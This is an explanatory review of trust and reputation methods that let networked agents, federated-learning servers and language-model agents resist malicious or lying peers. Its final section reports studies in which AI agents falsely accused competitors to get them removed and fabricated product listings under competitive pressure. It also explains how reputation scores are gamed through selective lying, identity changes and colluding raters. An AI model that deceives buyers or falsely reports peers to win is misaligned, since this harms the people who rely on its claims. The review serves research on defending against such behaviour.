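The gradient ∇fᵢ points uphill, and γ(t) is the step size. As in consensus, an agent trusts a neighbour while its trust history β is at least 0. A trusted neighbour j gets a weight of 1/(2·max(dᵢ, dⱼ)), where each agent's d is one more than the number of neighbours it trusts. Two legitimate agents that trust each other therefore give each other the same weight, which makes every legitimate agent's cost function count equally.

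Yemini and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, every legitimate agent converges to the exact optimum x* of the legitimate agents' costs. This holds for any number of malicious agents, any starting values and any observation window T₀, including none. The theorem assumes that:

- Trust observations are right on average and independent, and the legitimate agents form a connected network, as in consensus.
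- Every legitimate agent's cost function is bowl-shaped, with curvature of at least μ > 0, and its gradient changes at a limited rate.
- The permitted set is convex, closed and bounded, and malicious agents send only values inside it.
- The step sizes never increase, their sum is infinite, and the sum of their squares is finite.

The observations do not have to be independent, because the proof needs only that the probabilities of misjudging each neighbour add up to a finite total over all steps. Some kinds of dependent observations also meet this condition.

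### Why early errors wash out

Suppose the four legitimate robots from earlier want a common heading close to their original headings of 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees. Robot i's cost is ½(x − bᵢ)², where bᵢ is its original heading, so the best common heading is 25. The update becomes

xᵢ(t+1) = γ(t)·bᵢ + (1 − γ(t))·cᵢ(t).

Each robot keeps mixing in its original heading, which no liar can change. If the robots make no further errors, each step multiplies their average's distance from 25 degrees by 1 − γ(t), which is t/(t + 2) when γ(t) = 2/(t + 2). If the liar has pulled the average to 38 degrees by step 10, the deviation falls to 3.4 degrees at step 20, 0.6 at step 50 and 0.1 at step 100. Under plain consensus, the deviation would stay at 13 degrees because the robots no longer use their original headings.

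Later errors take longer to fade. A deviation falls to about 1% of its original size by the time the step number has grown tenfold, so one at step 1,000 takes until about step 10,000 to shrink that much.

The update has the same form as Ballotta and Yemini's gradual start, in which agents mix in their starting values with a weight λ. In that method λ shrinks exponentially, so its sum over all steps is finite and part of a late error remains. A weight of 2/(t + 2) has an infinite sum, which lets the error shrink to zero. Yemini and colleagues' theorem therefore implies that agents can reach the exact average with probability 1, without a window, by reducing the weight more slowly. However, they would converge more slowly, because a weight of 2/(t + 2) takes about 2,000 steps to fall to 0.1%, compared with 136 for the exponential version with c = 0.9 and a decay rate of 0.05.

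For the step size γ(t) = 2/(μ(t + 2)), Yemini and colleagues also bound the average squared distance from the optimum after T steps by

[4h(T − T₀) + C(T₀)] / [μ(T − T₀)(T − T₀ + 1)].

The function h describes the error that would exist without malicious agents. It grows roughly in proportion to the time T, so its contribution to the bound falls as 1/T. The malicious agents add a term C, which doesn't depend on T and shrinks exponentially as the window gets longer. Its contribution falls as 1/T², so in the long run the attack adds less to the bound than the error the method would have anyway.

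### Tests and the link to federated learning

Yemini and colleagues simulated 15 legitimate agents fitting a regression model with five parameters. Another 15 or 30 malicious agents, each connected to every legitimate one, always sent the permitted point farthest from the optimum. The means of α were close, at 0.55 for legitimate agents and 0.45 for malicious ones. The legitimate agents eventually recovered the optimum with every window tested, and windows of 100 steps or more removed most of the early disturbance. A multidimensional version of W-MSR did much worse, partly because it tolerates fewer malicious agents as the number of parameters grows.

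The simulations used step sizes a tenth of those in the rate theorem because the individual cost functions had a guaranteed curvature of only 0.1. The results therefore support the claim of convergence but don't test the proved rate.

Yemini and colleagues name federated learning as one application. Each client's loss on its own data could serve as its cost function, and the theorem would cover simple models such as regression with a penalty on large parameters. It wouldn't cover neural networks, whose losses are generally not bowl-shaped, or clients that estimate gradients from random samples of their data. The agents also exchange values directly, without a central server. A server would need its own source of α, and it couldn't measure the direction of arrival of an update sent over the internet.

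### Games in which each link has its own statistics

In an aggregative game, each player's cost depends on its own choice and on the total of everyone's choices. For example, a power company's profit depends on its own output and on the market price, which depends on total output. The players look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no player can lower its cost by changing only its own choice.

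In *Fast Distributed Algorithm for Aggregative Games in Malicious Environment*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) let the mean of α differ from link to link. They find that the time until all players classify their neighbours correctly depends mainly on the link whose mean is closest to 1/2. Suppose a thousand legitimate links have a mean of 0.7 and one has a mean of 0.55. After 500 observations of each link, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of an error on the weak link to 8%. The limit for all the other links combined is far below one in a billion, so improving them would achieve almost nothing.

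Guo and colleagues also describe the classification time as independent of the number of players. This can only be approximately true, because the number of weak links still matters. If ten links each have a mean of 0.55, the combined limit after 500 observations is 82%, compared with 8% for one link.

Another problem is that players estimate the total from their neighbours' messages, and a malicious player's false messages can still distort those estimates after it is excluded. In a simplified example, three companies produce 10, 20 and 30 units, and each starts with its own output as its estimate of the average. One round of averaging brings all three estimates to 20, the correct value. After that, each company updates its estimate using only changes in output. If a fake company reports 100 in the first round, all three estimates become 40. Excluding it afterwards doesn't correct them,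 because later updates don't use the original outputs again. The companies would then choose their outputs in response to a false total.

The error persists here as it does in plain consensus, even though each player also follows a gradient. To deal with it, Guo and colleagues add a mechanism for broadcasting trustworthiness and prove that the combined algorithm converges. The players also exchange messages several times between gradient steps, so they don't waste calculations while still learning whom to trust.

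### Detecting an event from yes-or-no reports

Some decisions have to be made at once, so errors have no time to fade. Cavorsi and colleagues study robots that each report whether a road has traffic. A fusion centre, a computer that combines the reports, decides whether there is traffic using one report and one trust observation per robot. It is given the error rate of legitimate robots and the distribution of α for legitimate robots and for malicious ones.

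In their first method, the centre decides which robots to trust and then weighs their reports. It divides the likelihood of a robot's α if the robot is legitimate by its likelihood if the robot is malicious, and trusts the robot if this ratio is high enough. In the experiment on the model road network, legitimate robots missed traffic 21% of the time and falsely reported it 8% of the time. A "yes" from a legitimate robot is thus 0.79/0.08, or 9.9, times as likely when there is traffic as when there isn't, and a "no" is 0.92/0.21, or 4.4, times as likely when there isn't. Roads were clear 1.8 times as often as they were congested. If the centre trusts four robots and they split two against two, their reports favour traffic by 9.9²/4.4², or about 5 to 1. This exceeds 1.8, so the centre decides that there is traffic.

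A stricter threshold in the first stage excludes more false reports but also discards more honest ones. Cavorsi and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises the error under the worst possible attack, in which every malicious robot always reports the opposite of the truth. To calculate this threshold, the centre needs an upper limit on the share of malicious robots.

The second method, a likelihood-ratio rule called A-GLRT, doesn't need this limit. The centre first assumes there is traffic and finds the most likely explanation of all the reports and trust observations, including which robots are malicious and how often they lie. It then does the same assuming the road is clear, and compares the two explanations. This method can recognise a legitimate robot even when its α is misleading. Suppose a robot has an α of 0 but reports traffic. Under the explanation that there is traffic and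 malicious robots always deny it, this robot must be legitimate, because a malicious one would have reported a clear road.

With 11 robots, there are 2,048 possible groups of malicious robots to check. Cavorsi and colleagues prove that the centre can instead try at most 122 values for how often malicious robots lie, making one comparison per robot for each value. They assume that malicious robots all lie at the same rate and don't coordinate their reports.

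In the experiment, six of the 11 robots were malicious or invented, and they sent false reports 99% of the time.

| Decision rule | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Knows which robots are malicious | 19.5% |
| A-GLRT | 29.0% |
| Two-stage rule | 30.5% |
| Always decides that the road is clear | 35.7% |
| Reputation over the last five tests | 49.1% |
| Reputation over the last test | 50.8% |
| Trusts every robot | 52.0% |

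The reputation rules ignored robots that had disagreed with the centre's decision in at least half of the recent tests. With six liars among 11 robots, the liars often determined that decision, so legitimate robots that disagreed with it lost reputation. Trust observations avoid this problem. On average, the first stage would accept about four of the five legitimate robots and only one of the six liars.

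The improvement is smaller than the comparison with the reputation rules suggests. Since roads were clear 64.3% of the time, a centre that always answered "clear" would be wrong in 35.7% of cases, only five to seven percentage points more than with the two new methods. Even the rule that was given the liars' identities was wrong 19.5% of the time, whereas the model predicts less than 3% for five independent reports with the stated error rates. The robots may have made the same mistakes, or some decisions may have relied on very few legitimate reports, since each robot reported on the road segment it was using.

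Some of the remaining gap comes from using a single trust observation per robot. If the centre added up observations over many tests, as agents do in consensus, it could identify the malicious robots more reliably and approach the 19.5%.

### Judging an agent that nobody nearby can hear

Radio links don't always work in both directions. A robot with a strong transmitter may reach a distant robot whose replies are too weak to receive. Many algorithms for such networks require each agent to know how many others receive its messages, so it has to judge whether those receivers are legitimate without any trust observations of them.

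*Learning Trust Over Directed Graphs in Multiagent Systems* (Akgün, Gil and colleagues, 2022) lets agents pass on their opinions. Each opinion is a number between 0 and 1, where 1/2 or more means trust. If an agent can hear another directly, its opinion of that agent is 1 when β is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. For every other agent, it averages its previous opinion with those of the neighbours it hears and trusts. All opinions start at 1.

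Suppose legitimate robot A transmits to B, B to C, and C to A. C also transmits to a malicious robot M, but only A can hear M. The table shows the robots' opinions of M after A has concluded that M is malicious. In the last column, a second malicious robot, G, acts as a go-between and keeps telling C that M is trustworthy, while C still trusts G.

| Step | A | B | C | C, misled by G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
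| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.56 |

Without G, B stops trusting M at step 2, and C stops trusting M at step 4. With G's false opinion in the average, C's opinion of M approaches 0.5 but never drops below it, so C keeps trusting M. However, C can hear G and collects trust observations of G. If C stops trusting G after step 5, C's opinion of M falls to 0.29 at the next step.

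Akgün and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, there is a finite time after which every legitimate agent classifies every other agent correctly. The proof assumes that trust observations are independent and right on average, and that information can travel from any legitimate agent to any other through legitimate agents alone. It also assumes that, for each malicious agent, at least one legitimate agent can receive its messages.

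The last condition matters because opinions need a source of evidence. If A couldn't hear M either, the three robots would only average one another's opinions, and a false opinion from G could last forever, like an early error in consensus. Akgün and colleagues tested such a case with two legitimate and two malicious agents. Only one malicious agent could reach the legitimate ones, and in all ten trials the legitimate agents failed to identify the other. They would have failed even if the first malicious agent had sent no opinions, since agents begin by trusting everyone.

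Once all agents judge the neighbours they hear correctly, the remaining time is at most

l / log₂[1/(1 − k⁻ˡ)]

steps, where k is the largest number of agents that any legitimate agent hears, including itself, and l is the greatest distance that information has to travel. In the example without G, k is 3 and l is 2, so the limit is about 12 steps, compared with the four actually needed. Akgün and colleagues measure l across the whole network, but this can make the limit too low. A malicious agent may provide a short route between two distant legitimate ones, and true opinions can't rely on that route.

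The limit can also be far too high. For 20 legitimate agents in a one-way ring, it exceeds six million steps, but in a simulation with 30 malicious agents added to such a ring, the whole process took 66. Rings of 40 and 80 legitimate agents, again outnumbered by malicious ones, took 109 and 192 steps. Random networks of the same three sizes took 49, 64 and 76 steps, because opinions had shorter distances to travel. The malicious agents in these tests always sent the opposite of the truth about everyone.

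Robots that can hear the same peer could also pool their judgements in a vote. Mallmann-Trenn, Cavorsi and Gil's *Crowd Vetting* (2021) uses collaboration between robots to reject adversaries and applies this to flocking. If five legitimate robots each independently misjudge a peer one time in six, a simple majority vote is wrong only about 3.5% of the time. If three malicious robots also vote and always choose the wrong answer, the correct answer wins a majority only when all five legitimate robots are right, which happens 40% of the time. Each robot therefore needs to decide which voters to trust before it counts their votes.

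### Are trust observations too much to assume?

Chen, Wen and Li (2025) object in *Resilient Multi-Dimensional Consensus and Distributed Optimization* that the requirement for trust values is "quite strong to some extent". Their distributed optimisation method uses only the values that agents send. When an attacker blocks a link, the receiver uses the last value that arrived.

Chen and colleagues instead assume a known limit F on the number of malicious agents and require each agent to receive messages from at least (d + 1)F + 1 others, where d is the number of parameters. Yemini and colleagues' test had five parameters and 30 malicious agents, so each agent would need at least 181 neighbours, but the whole network had only 45 agents.

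The cost functions must also be redundant, meaning that leaving out any group of a certain size doesn't change the optimum. The robots' headings don't meet this condition, because the best heading is 20 degrees for the robots at 10, 20 and 30 degrees but 30 degrees for those at 20, 30 and 40. In machine learning, the condition is more plausible when all clients have similar data.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents seeing only one another's values can't be sure of finding the exact optimum without further assumptions about the cost functions. A malicious agent can follow the algorithm perfectly but use a false cost function, which lets it move the optimum to any point. Trust observations can solve this problem only if they expose that agent, and radio fingerprints may not expose it.

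An advantage of trust observations is that Yemini and colleagues' agents don't need to know the means of α, the number of attackers or other agents' cost functions. Trust observations may also become easier to obtain. Gil and colleagues expect 6G mobile networks to provide positions as a default service, and a receiver could compare these with the positions that agents report. But they say that research on using such information to measure trust is still insufficient.

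## What happens when an attacker behaves well part of the time or changes identity?

Most of the guarantees so far assume that a malicious agent misbehaves at every step and keeps the same identity. In an on-off attack, the agent behaves well part of the time to keep its trust score high. Faults can also be intermittent, as when a sensor occasionally reports a wrong position.

An attacker that lies only occasionally takes longer to do damage, but it can eventually do as much as one that lies constantly. Suppose the liar among the five robots reports 90 degrees in six rounds out of twenty and the group's current average in the others. Each lie moves the honest robots' average a fifth of the remaining way to 90, so after six lies it has risen from 25 to 73 degrees. It keeps rising for as long as they trust the liar.

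### Why a fixed threshold fails

The trust history β adds up α − 1/2, and an agent trusts a neighbour while β is at least 0. Suppose α averages 0.7 on good messages and 0.3 on bad ones. If a neighbour misbehaves in a fraction p of steps, its α averages 0.7 − 0.4p, so β changes on average by

0.7 − 0.4p − 0.5 = 0.2(1 − 2p)

per step. This is positive for any p below 1/2, so β eventually grows without limit and the neighbour stays trusted for good. At p = 0.3, β rises by 0.08 per step. A longer observation window only makes the wrong verdict more certain.

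Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.65 would let agents exclude neighbours that misbehave in more than 12.5% of steps. But agents would have to know that honest links average 0.7, and those links would exceed the threshold by only 0.05. In the earlier example of 30 agents, a margin that small required a window of more than 3,000 steps.

Reputation scores can also miss a client that misbehaves only part of the time. If a client behaves badly in 30% of rounds, the moving average of its outcomes settles near 0.7. With a forgetting factor of λ = 0.9, the score typically varies by about 0.1 around that value, so it almost never falls to an exclusion threshold of 0.3 like Zeng's. Wrong verdicts make the client even harder to distinguish from an honest one. If 17% of verdicts are wrong, its score settles at 0.63 and an honest client's at 0.83.

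### Comparing neighbours with the most trusted one

To deal with on-off behaviour, Aydın, Akgün and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Resilient Consensus under Intermittent Faulty and Malicious Transmissions*, replace the fixed threshold with a comparison. At each step t, agent i finds the neighbour with the largest β, and trusts every neighbour j for which

(largest β) − βᵢⱼ(t) ≤ ξ·(t + 1)^γ,

where ξ is positive and γ is between 0.5 and 1.

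The gap between two honest neighbours comes only from noise and grows roughly as √t, while the gap between an honest neighbour and an on-off attacker grows in proportion to t, by 0.4p per step in the example. A threshold that grows faster than √t but more slowly than t eventually separates attackers from honest neighbours. The agent doesn't need to know the attack rate, the number of attackers or the means of α.

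Hoeffding's inequality again limits the errors. If D is the difference between an honest neighbour's mean α and a malicious one's, the probability of trusting the malicious neighbour after n observations is at most

exp(−(nD − ξn^γ)²/(2n)),

once nD exceeds the threshold. (The paper's lemma has a plus sign in place of the minus, but its proof gives a minus.)

The method requires three conditions:

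- All honest links have the same mean α, which is higher than the overall mean of every malicious neighbour.
- Observations of each neighbour are independent over time and follow a distribution that doesn't change.
- The network is fixed, and the legitimate agents are connected to one another.

Aydın and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the agents classify all their neighbours correctly from some finite time onward and reach agreement.

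The first condition is stricter than the one it replaces. A fixed threshold of 1/2 accepts two honest links whose trust values average 0.8 and 0.7. Under the new rule, the gap between their summed trust values grows by 0.1 per step on average, so the agent eventually excludes the honest neighbour with the lower mean. A wall that weakens one robot's signal could cause this.

In simulations with 10 legitimate and 15 malicious agents, the legitimate agents reached agreement in every trial. When all of the attackers' messages were false but only 20% lowered the sender's α, the attackers stayed trusted longer and shifted the result more. When 80% of their messages lowered α, the legitimate agents detected them quickly, and most of the remaining error came from honest neighbours that the narrow threshold had excluded.

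### Random and dependent attacks

An attacker may also change its rate over time, perhaps lying low after a series of attacks. Its behaviour then depends on its own past, and so do the trust observations. In April 2025, Akgün and colleagues extended the method to such attackers, including groups that coordinate. They allow any threshold ξₜ that eventually satisfies

ξₜ ≥ √((1 + ε)(t + 1)·ln(t + 1))

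for some ε above 0. The attackers must also misbehave often enough that

D·Σ pₘ(k) ≥ ξₜ + √((1 + ε)(t + 1)·ln(t + 1)),

where D is now the difference in mean α between good and bad messages. The sum runs over all steps up to t, and pₘ(k) is the lowest probability with which attacker m misbehaves at step k, whatever it has done before.

Any constant attack rate above zero eventually meets this condition. A rate that falls to zero can also meet the condition if it falls more slowly than 1/√t. The theorem doesn't cover agents that misbehave more rarely, and noise can hide them. It also requires observations of honest neighbours to be independent over time and share one mean.

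The next table uses the lowest permitted threshold, with ε = 0.005, for the example in which α averages 0.7 on good messages and 0.3 on bad ones. It shows when the average gap rises above the threshold and stays there, and how many bad messages the attacker has sent by then.

| Share of bad messages | Gap per step | Steps until exclusion | Bad messages by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 | 18 | 18 |
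| 50% | 0.20 | 120 | 60 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 420 | 130 |
| 10% | 0.04 | 5,400 | 540 |

The threshold therefore eventually excludes agents that attack only rarely, but they send more bad messages before it does. In consensus, early errors permanently shift the result, so exclusion may come too late to protect it.

The proof wrongly treats exp(−x/2) as a constant multiple of exp(−x). Without that step, the error probabilities sum to infinity when ε is small. Either assuming that observations of different neighbours are independent or raising the threshold by a factor of √2 repairs the proof. Even then, the paper's upper bound on the probability of later errors is useless for its own simulation settings, where it is about four million rather than below 1.

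Those simulations are more encouraging than the limit. They used 20 legitimate and 30 malicious agents, four attack patterns and the same means of α as in the table. The legitimate agents identified constant attackers after about 20 steps, close to the 18 calculated above, and took longer with the others. After 200 steps, they had nearly reached agreement in all four cases, although attackers that took longer to identify shifted the result more. The pattern in which attacks became rarer had only about half the guaranteed misbehaviour that the theorem requires, so the method can work somewhat beyond its guarantee.

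### On-off clients in federated learning

A federated learning server faces the same problem when a client alternates between honest and harmful updates. Younesi and colleagues tested FLARE, their system that gives each client three scores, against attackers that send harmful updates 30% of the time. FLARE adds 0.05 to a client's reputation after good behaviour and subtracts 0.15 after suspicious behaviour, so the reputation falls on average only if the server flags more than a quarter of the client's rounds.

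If the server recognises every harmful update, these attackers lose an average of 0.01 reputation per round and take about 20 rounds to fall from the starting value of 0.5 to 0.3. If the server misses one in five harmful updates, it flags only 24% of their rounds, and their reputation rises. The published algorithm recalculates a client's reputation from its three scores whenever the client takes part. This overwrites the additions and subtractions, so it isn't clear how much they affect the results.

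The measured effect is still substantial. The table shows the model's accuracy when 20% of clients attack in this way.

| Version of FLARE | Handwritten digits | House numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 92.5% | 83.7% | 87.0% |
| Without reputation decay | 84.7% | 79.1% | 80.2% |
| Without partial weights | 80.6% | 75.1% | 76.1% |

Reputation decay is meant to stop clients from regaining full trust after a short spell of good behaviour. Removing it reduced performance by 5 to 8 percentage points against on-off attackers, compared with 2 to 5 against attackers who used wrong labels. Even against on-off attackers, partial weights made a bigger difference than decay.

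If reputation is a plain moving average, attackers can regain it by behaving well. Rahmati and Rahmati (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation*, simulated 50 clients that jointly learned to detect network intrusions. A fifth of them began sending reversed updates in round 10. With λ = 0.9, these attackers' scores fell from 1.0 to below 0.3 by round 30, while honest clients stayed above 0.85. Around rounds 40 to 50, some attackers sent honest updates and their scores temporarily recovered.

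Rahmati and Rahmati conclude that the moving average prevents a score from recovering quickly, but ten perfect rounds would raise it from 0.3 to 0.76. Their evidence is also weak because they describe encryption that lets the server see only the sum of the updates, yet the server needs individual updates to calculate the scores.

A worker can also build a good record first and misbehave later. In the 2019 scheme of Kang and colleagues, the publisher of a training task selects workers whose reputation exceeds a threshold, so a good record helps such a worker get selected. But the publisher still removes updates it identifies as poisoned and records bad behaviour in a shared ledger, where other publishers can see it before choosing workers.

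### How long should a server remember?

Scoring a peer over a long history delays detection when it turns bad, but scoring it over a short history lets it regain trust quickly. The table shows this tradeoff for a moving average with a threshold of 0.5. The last column assumes that an honest client fails one check in ten by mistake.

| λ | Bad rounds to fall from 1 to below 0.5 | Good rounds to rise from 0 to above 0.5 | Share of rounds in which the honest client is below 0.5 |
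|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | About 10% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 7 | Below 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 69 | Practically none |

No single factor makes the server quick to detect a change, slow to forgive and fair to honest clients. Systems such as RoboTrust and FLARE therefore make trust slower to gain than to lose. This reduces how often an attacker can misbehave without losing reputation, but it also makes the system less tolerant of wrong verdicts. If a good round adds 0.05 and a bad one subtracts 0.95, the break-even point is 5% bad rounds, and an honest client that wrongly fails more checks than that will eventually lose all its reputation. Even FLARE's break-even point of 25% could be too strict for a filter like Bouchiha and Blanc's, which rejected honest clients about 26% of the time in some tests.

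With the growing threshold in consensus, a neighbour's past good behaviour delays its exclusion, because β includes every past observation. Suppose a neighbour behaves well for 1,000 steps and then sends only bad messages. With the threshold from the earlier table, the agent needs about 235 more steps to exclude it, compared with 18 for a neighbour that is bad from the start. Exclusion would take much longer with the fixed threshold, because β would have risen to 200 and would take another 1,000 steps to return to zero.

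### When does a new identity pay?

All these methods attach the record to an identity. A peer with a bad record can abandon its identity and return under a new one, which is known as whitewashing. Whether this helps the peer depends on the score newcomers receive.

| Newcomer's score | Used in | Effect of a new identity for a peer with a score of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Rahmati and Rahmati's system | Gains 0.8 |
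| 0.5 | Beta reputation, FLARE | Gains 0.3 |
| 0 | RoboTrust, co-utility | Loses 0.2 |

A starting score of 1.0 is especially risky in Rahmati and Rahmati's system because the server gives 70% of the places in each round to the clients with the highest scores, and no established client can rank above a newcomer. Younesi and colleagues avoid this problem in FLARE by assuming that there are no forged identities.

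*Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility* (Domingo-Ferrer, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, 2021) describes a co-utile protocol, meaning one that is in every participant's own interest to follow. Newcomers start with a score of 0, and the system resets negative scores to 0 after each change to the model, so a peer can never improve its score by changing identity. Peers benefit from a good reputation because the server may discard updates from peers with low scores but never discards those from peers above a set threshold. Peers also pass their updates to the server through other peers, so the server can't link one peer's successive updates and use them to infer its private data.

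Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues report experiments in which the protocols reduce the effect of attacks and give self-interested peers a reason to follow the rules. These incentives don't deter an attacker that cares only about damaging the model, and the design assumes that such attackers are a minority.

A starting score of 0 doesn't stop on-off attacks either. A good update adds δ/2 to the score of its author and δ/2 to that of the first peer that passes it on, while a bad update subtracts δ from its author's score. An author therefore gains reputation from its own updates as long as the server recognises fewer than a third of them as bad.

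Honest newcomers start with the same low score as the worst offenders, so the server may discard their first updates. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues reduce this problem by letting peers forward updates from others with slightly lower scores. This lets newcomers start earning reputation.

The consensus methods with growing thresholds assume a fixed set of agents, so they don't cover newcomers. If an honest robot joined the earlier example after 1,000 steps with a β of 0, it would be 200 behind the established robots, while the threshold would be only 83 and wouldn't reach 200 until about step 4,700. Agents could instead compare two neighbours over just the period when both were present, but that would give a malicious robot a clean record each time it returned under a new name.

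### Fake identities and peer ratings

An attacker can shed bad ratings by abandoning its identity. It can also use fake identities to add false good ratings, which is called a Sybil attack. Suppose an agent has seen a peer behave well twice and badly eight times, which gives a Beta score of 0.25. If twenty fake identities each report one good experience with that peer, and the agent gives these reports the same weight as its own observations, the score rises to 0.72.

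The starting score also affects how much the fake identities' reports count. If the agent weights each report by the rater's own score, and newcomers start at 0.5, the twenty reports count as ten and the peer's score is 0.59. Under subjective logic, an unknown rater has a belief of 0, so its report adds nothing and the peer's score stays at 0.25. The fake identities would first have to earn credibility with accurate reports.

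In the co-utility system, scores depend on the server's verdicts about updates instead of on peers' opinions, but other peers still keep the scores. The system assigns each peer an odd number of score-keepers, at least three, by applying a fixed mathematical function to the peer's pseudonym. This makes it harder for a peer to have accomplices keep its score.

Assigning score-keepers at random works only while fake identities are a small minority. If 20% of identities belong to one attacker, that attacker controls at least two of a peer's three score-keepers about 10% of the time, and at least three of five about 6% of the time. At 50%, the attacker has a majority half the time, however many score-keepers there are. Starting newcomers with a reputation of 0 doesn't reduce this risk, because the system ignores it when choosing score-keepers.

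## Do trust scores work among AI agents that rate one another?

AI agents built on language models, the technology behind chatbots, now write advertisements, buy services and delegate work to other agents. An agent that wants to hire an unfamiliar agent has little evidence to judge it by. No fixed rule predicts what a good advertisement or research summary should contain, so the agent can't calculate a residual as a controller does. Messages sent over the internet also carry no physical signal to compare. The agent has to rely mostly on ratings from other agents and occasional checks, often by another language model.

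Raters may compete with the agents they rate, and they tend to make the same mistakes as one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models often choose the same wrong answer, especially if they are accurate or related. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Ten raters that run on the same model may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

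### Reputation-weighted reporting

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) simulates agents that compete for votes on marketing posts, compete for chatbot users, or fish in a shared lake. Half the agents tend to break the rules because of their instructions or earlier training on unrelated harmful material, such as bad medical advice. Any agent can report another.

If one report is enough to remove an agent, rule-breakers can use false reports to eliminate competitors. Agents trained on harmful material did this in the marketing and chatbot simulations without being trained to. The system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing simulation, the reports from agents trained on harmful material were mostly accurate, probably because overfishing by others reduced their own catch.

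Ye and Steinhardt's RepVote gives each reporter a Beta score:

reliability = (v + 2)/(v + f + 3),

where v is the number of its reports that a check confirmed and f the number that a check rejected. Each report adds the reporter's reliability to the accused agent's suspicion total. When the total reaches 2/3, a small language model checks the accused agent's recent actions, and the system removes the agent if it finds a clear violation. The system then updates the reporters' scores and resets the total. A newcomer starts at 2/3, so it can trigger a check alone. After one rejected report its score is 1/2, and it needs support from another reporter.

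An agent can exploit this formula by mixing true and false reports. If a fraction p of its reports are false, its score approaches 1 − p, so it can lie in almost a third of its reports and still trigger checks on its own. Counting each false report three times lowers this limit to one in seven. EscRepVote increases the penalty with each false report, counting the first as 3, the second as 6, the third as 9, and so on. The table shows how many accurate reports an agent needs to keep its score at 2/3.

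| False reports | Equal weights | Triple penalty | Growing penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 30 | 90 |
| 10 | 20 | 60 | 330 |

Ye and Steinhardt prove that, with the growing penalty, any constant share of false reports eventually drives an agent's score to zero. But an agent that lies less and less often can keep its score up. It can make 9 false reports out of 300 without its score falling below 2/3, compared with 100 under equal weights.

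The growing penalty also affects honest agents, because reporters and checkers both make mistakes. If checks reject every twentieth report from an honest agent, its score falls below 2/3 at its 120th report and eventually approaches zero. The simulations lasted only 15 rounds, probably too few to show this.

The next table compares how quickly each system removed bad agents and good ones. A score of 1 means the system did no better than removing agents at random, and a score of 2 means it removed bad agents at roughly twice the rate of good ones. The first three columns cover agents trained on harmful material. The last column gives the lowest score across all 12 settings, which also include three kinds of aggressive or abusive instructions.

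| System | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Lowest of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove after any report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Check every report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

EscRepVote ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 settings. Removing false reporters often worked better when bad agents had instructions to abuse the system, because their many false reports exposed them. But it also removed good agents that made a single mistake. The exact scores are uncertain, since EscRepVote scored 2.76 in the marketing setting over eight runs but 3.40 in a separate test of four runs.

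Reputation did little to reduce checking overall. Averaged over 12 settings, EscRepVote did almost the same amount of checking as a system that checks every report. It did less in 8 of the settings, and its checking ranged from 0.63 to 1.71 times that of the other system.

### Penalties based on complaints

Sometimes a platform can't check claims at all. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulate an online market in which language models write product listings. Under competitive pressure, the models' fabrication rates were 63–80% even when their instructions told them to be honest. The platform sees only complaints, some of them mistaken, and lowers a seller's reputation r by

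c·(1 + λr)·max(0, D − τ),

where D is the seller's complaint rate and τ is slightly above the rate that honest sellers would receive by mistake. The constant c sets the overall severity. The penalty rises with reputation because buyers check trusted sellers' claims less carefully, so each complaint probably represents more deception. With λ at 3.6, the same complaint rate costs a seller with a perfect reputation 4.6 times as much as one with a reputation of zero.

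The platform estimates τ from the sellers with the fewest complaints, which works only if nearly honest sellers are the largest group. Penalties also deter only agents that connect lost sales with their own lies. In the simulations, sellers became more honest when a note after each fall in reputation prompted them to reconsider their behaviour. Stating the penalty rule in advance didn't produce the same self-correction in their reasoning.

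### Reputation as shared memory

Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, describe Cairn, a service that pools agents' experiences. Before using a tool, a data source or another agent, an agent can look up its score, and afterwards it can submit a rating between 0 and 1. A rating of 0.8 adds 0.8 to the good count g and 0.2 to the bad count b, and both counts halve every three days. The score is

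c·(g + 1)/(g + b + 2) + (1 − c)/2, where c = (g + b)/(g + b + 3).

The confidence c pulls the score towards 0.5 when there is little evidence. A newcomer whose first rating is 0 therefore falls only to 0.46, compared with 0.33 under the ordinary Beta formula.

Chard and colleagues tested the scoring method with six types of simulated agents.

| Type | Answers | Ratings of others |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Always correct | Truthful |
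| Faulty | Sometimes correct | Truthful |
| Persistent liar | Always wrong | Truthful |
| Slanderer | Always wrong | 0 for everyone |
| Colluder | Correct only for accomplices | 1 for accomplices, 0 for others |
| Camouflaged | Correct at first, then wrong | Truthful |

Averaged over 100 runs, faulty agents' final scores were within 0.017 of their true accuracy. The system detected 95% of camouflaged agents before the simulation ended, and the rest when the simulation ran longer.

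Detection depended heavily on how agents chose partners. When they chose at random, the F1 score for catching liars was 1.00. When they favoured partners in proportion to their scores, it was 0.94. But when they used only partners with a score of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.2, it fell to 0.07. Agents that nobody uses receive no new ratings, and the old evidence against them fades. For example, an agent with ten ratings of 0 has a score of 0.18, which rises to 0.44 after nine days without new ratings.

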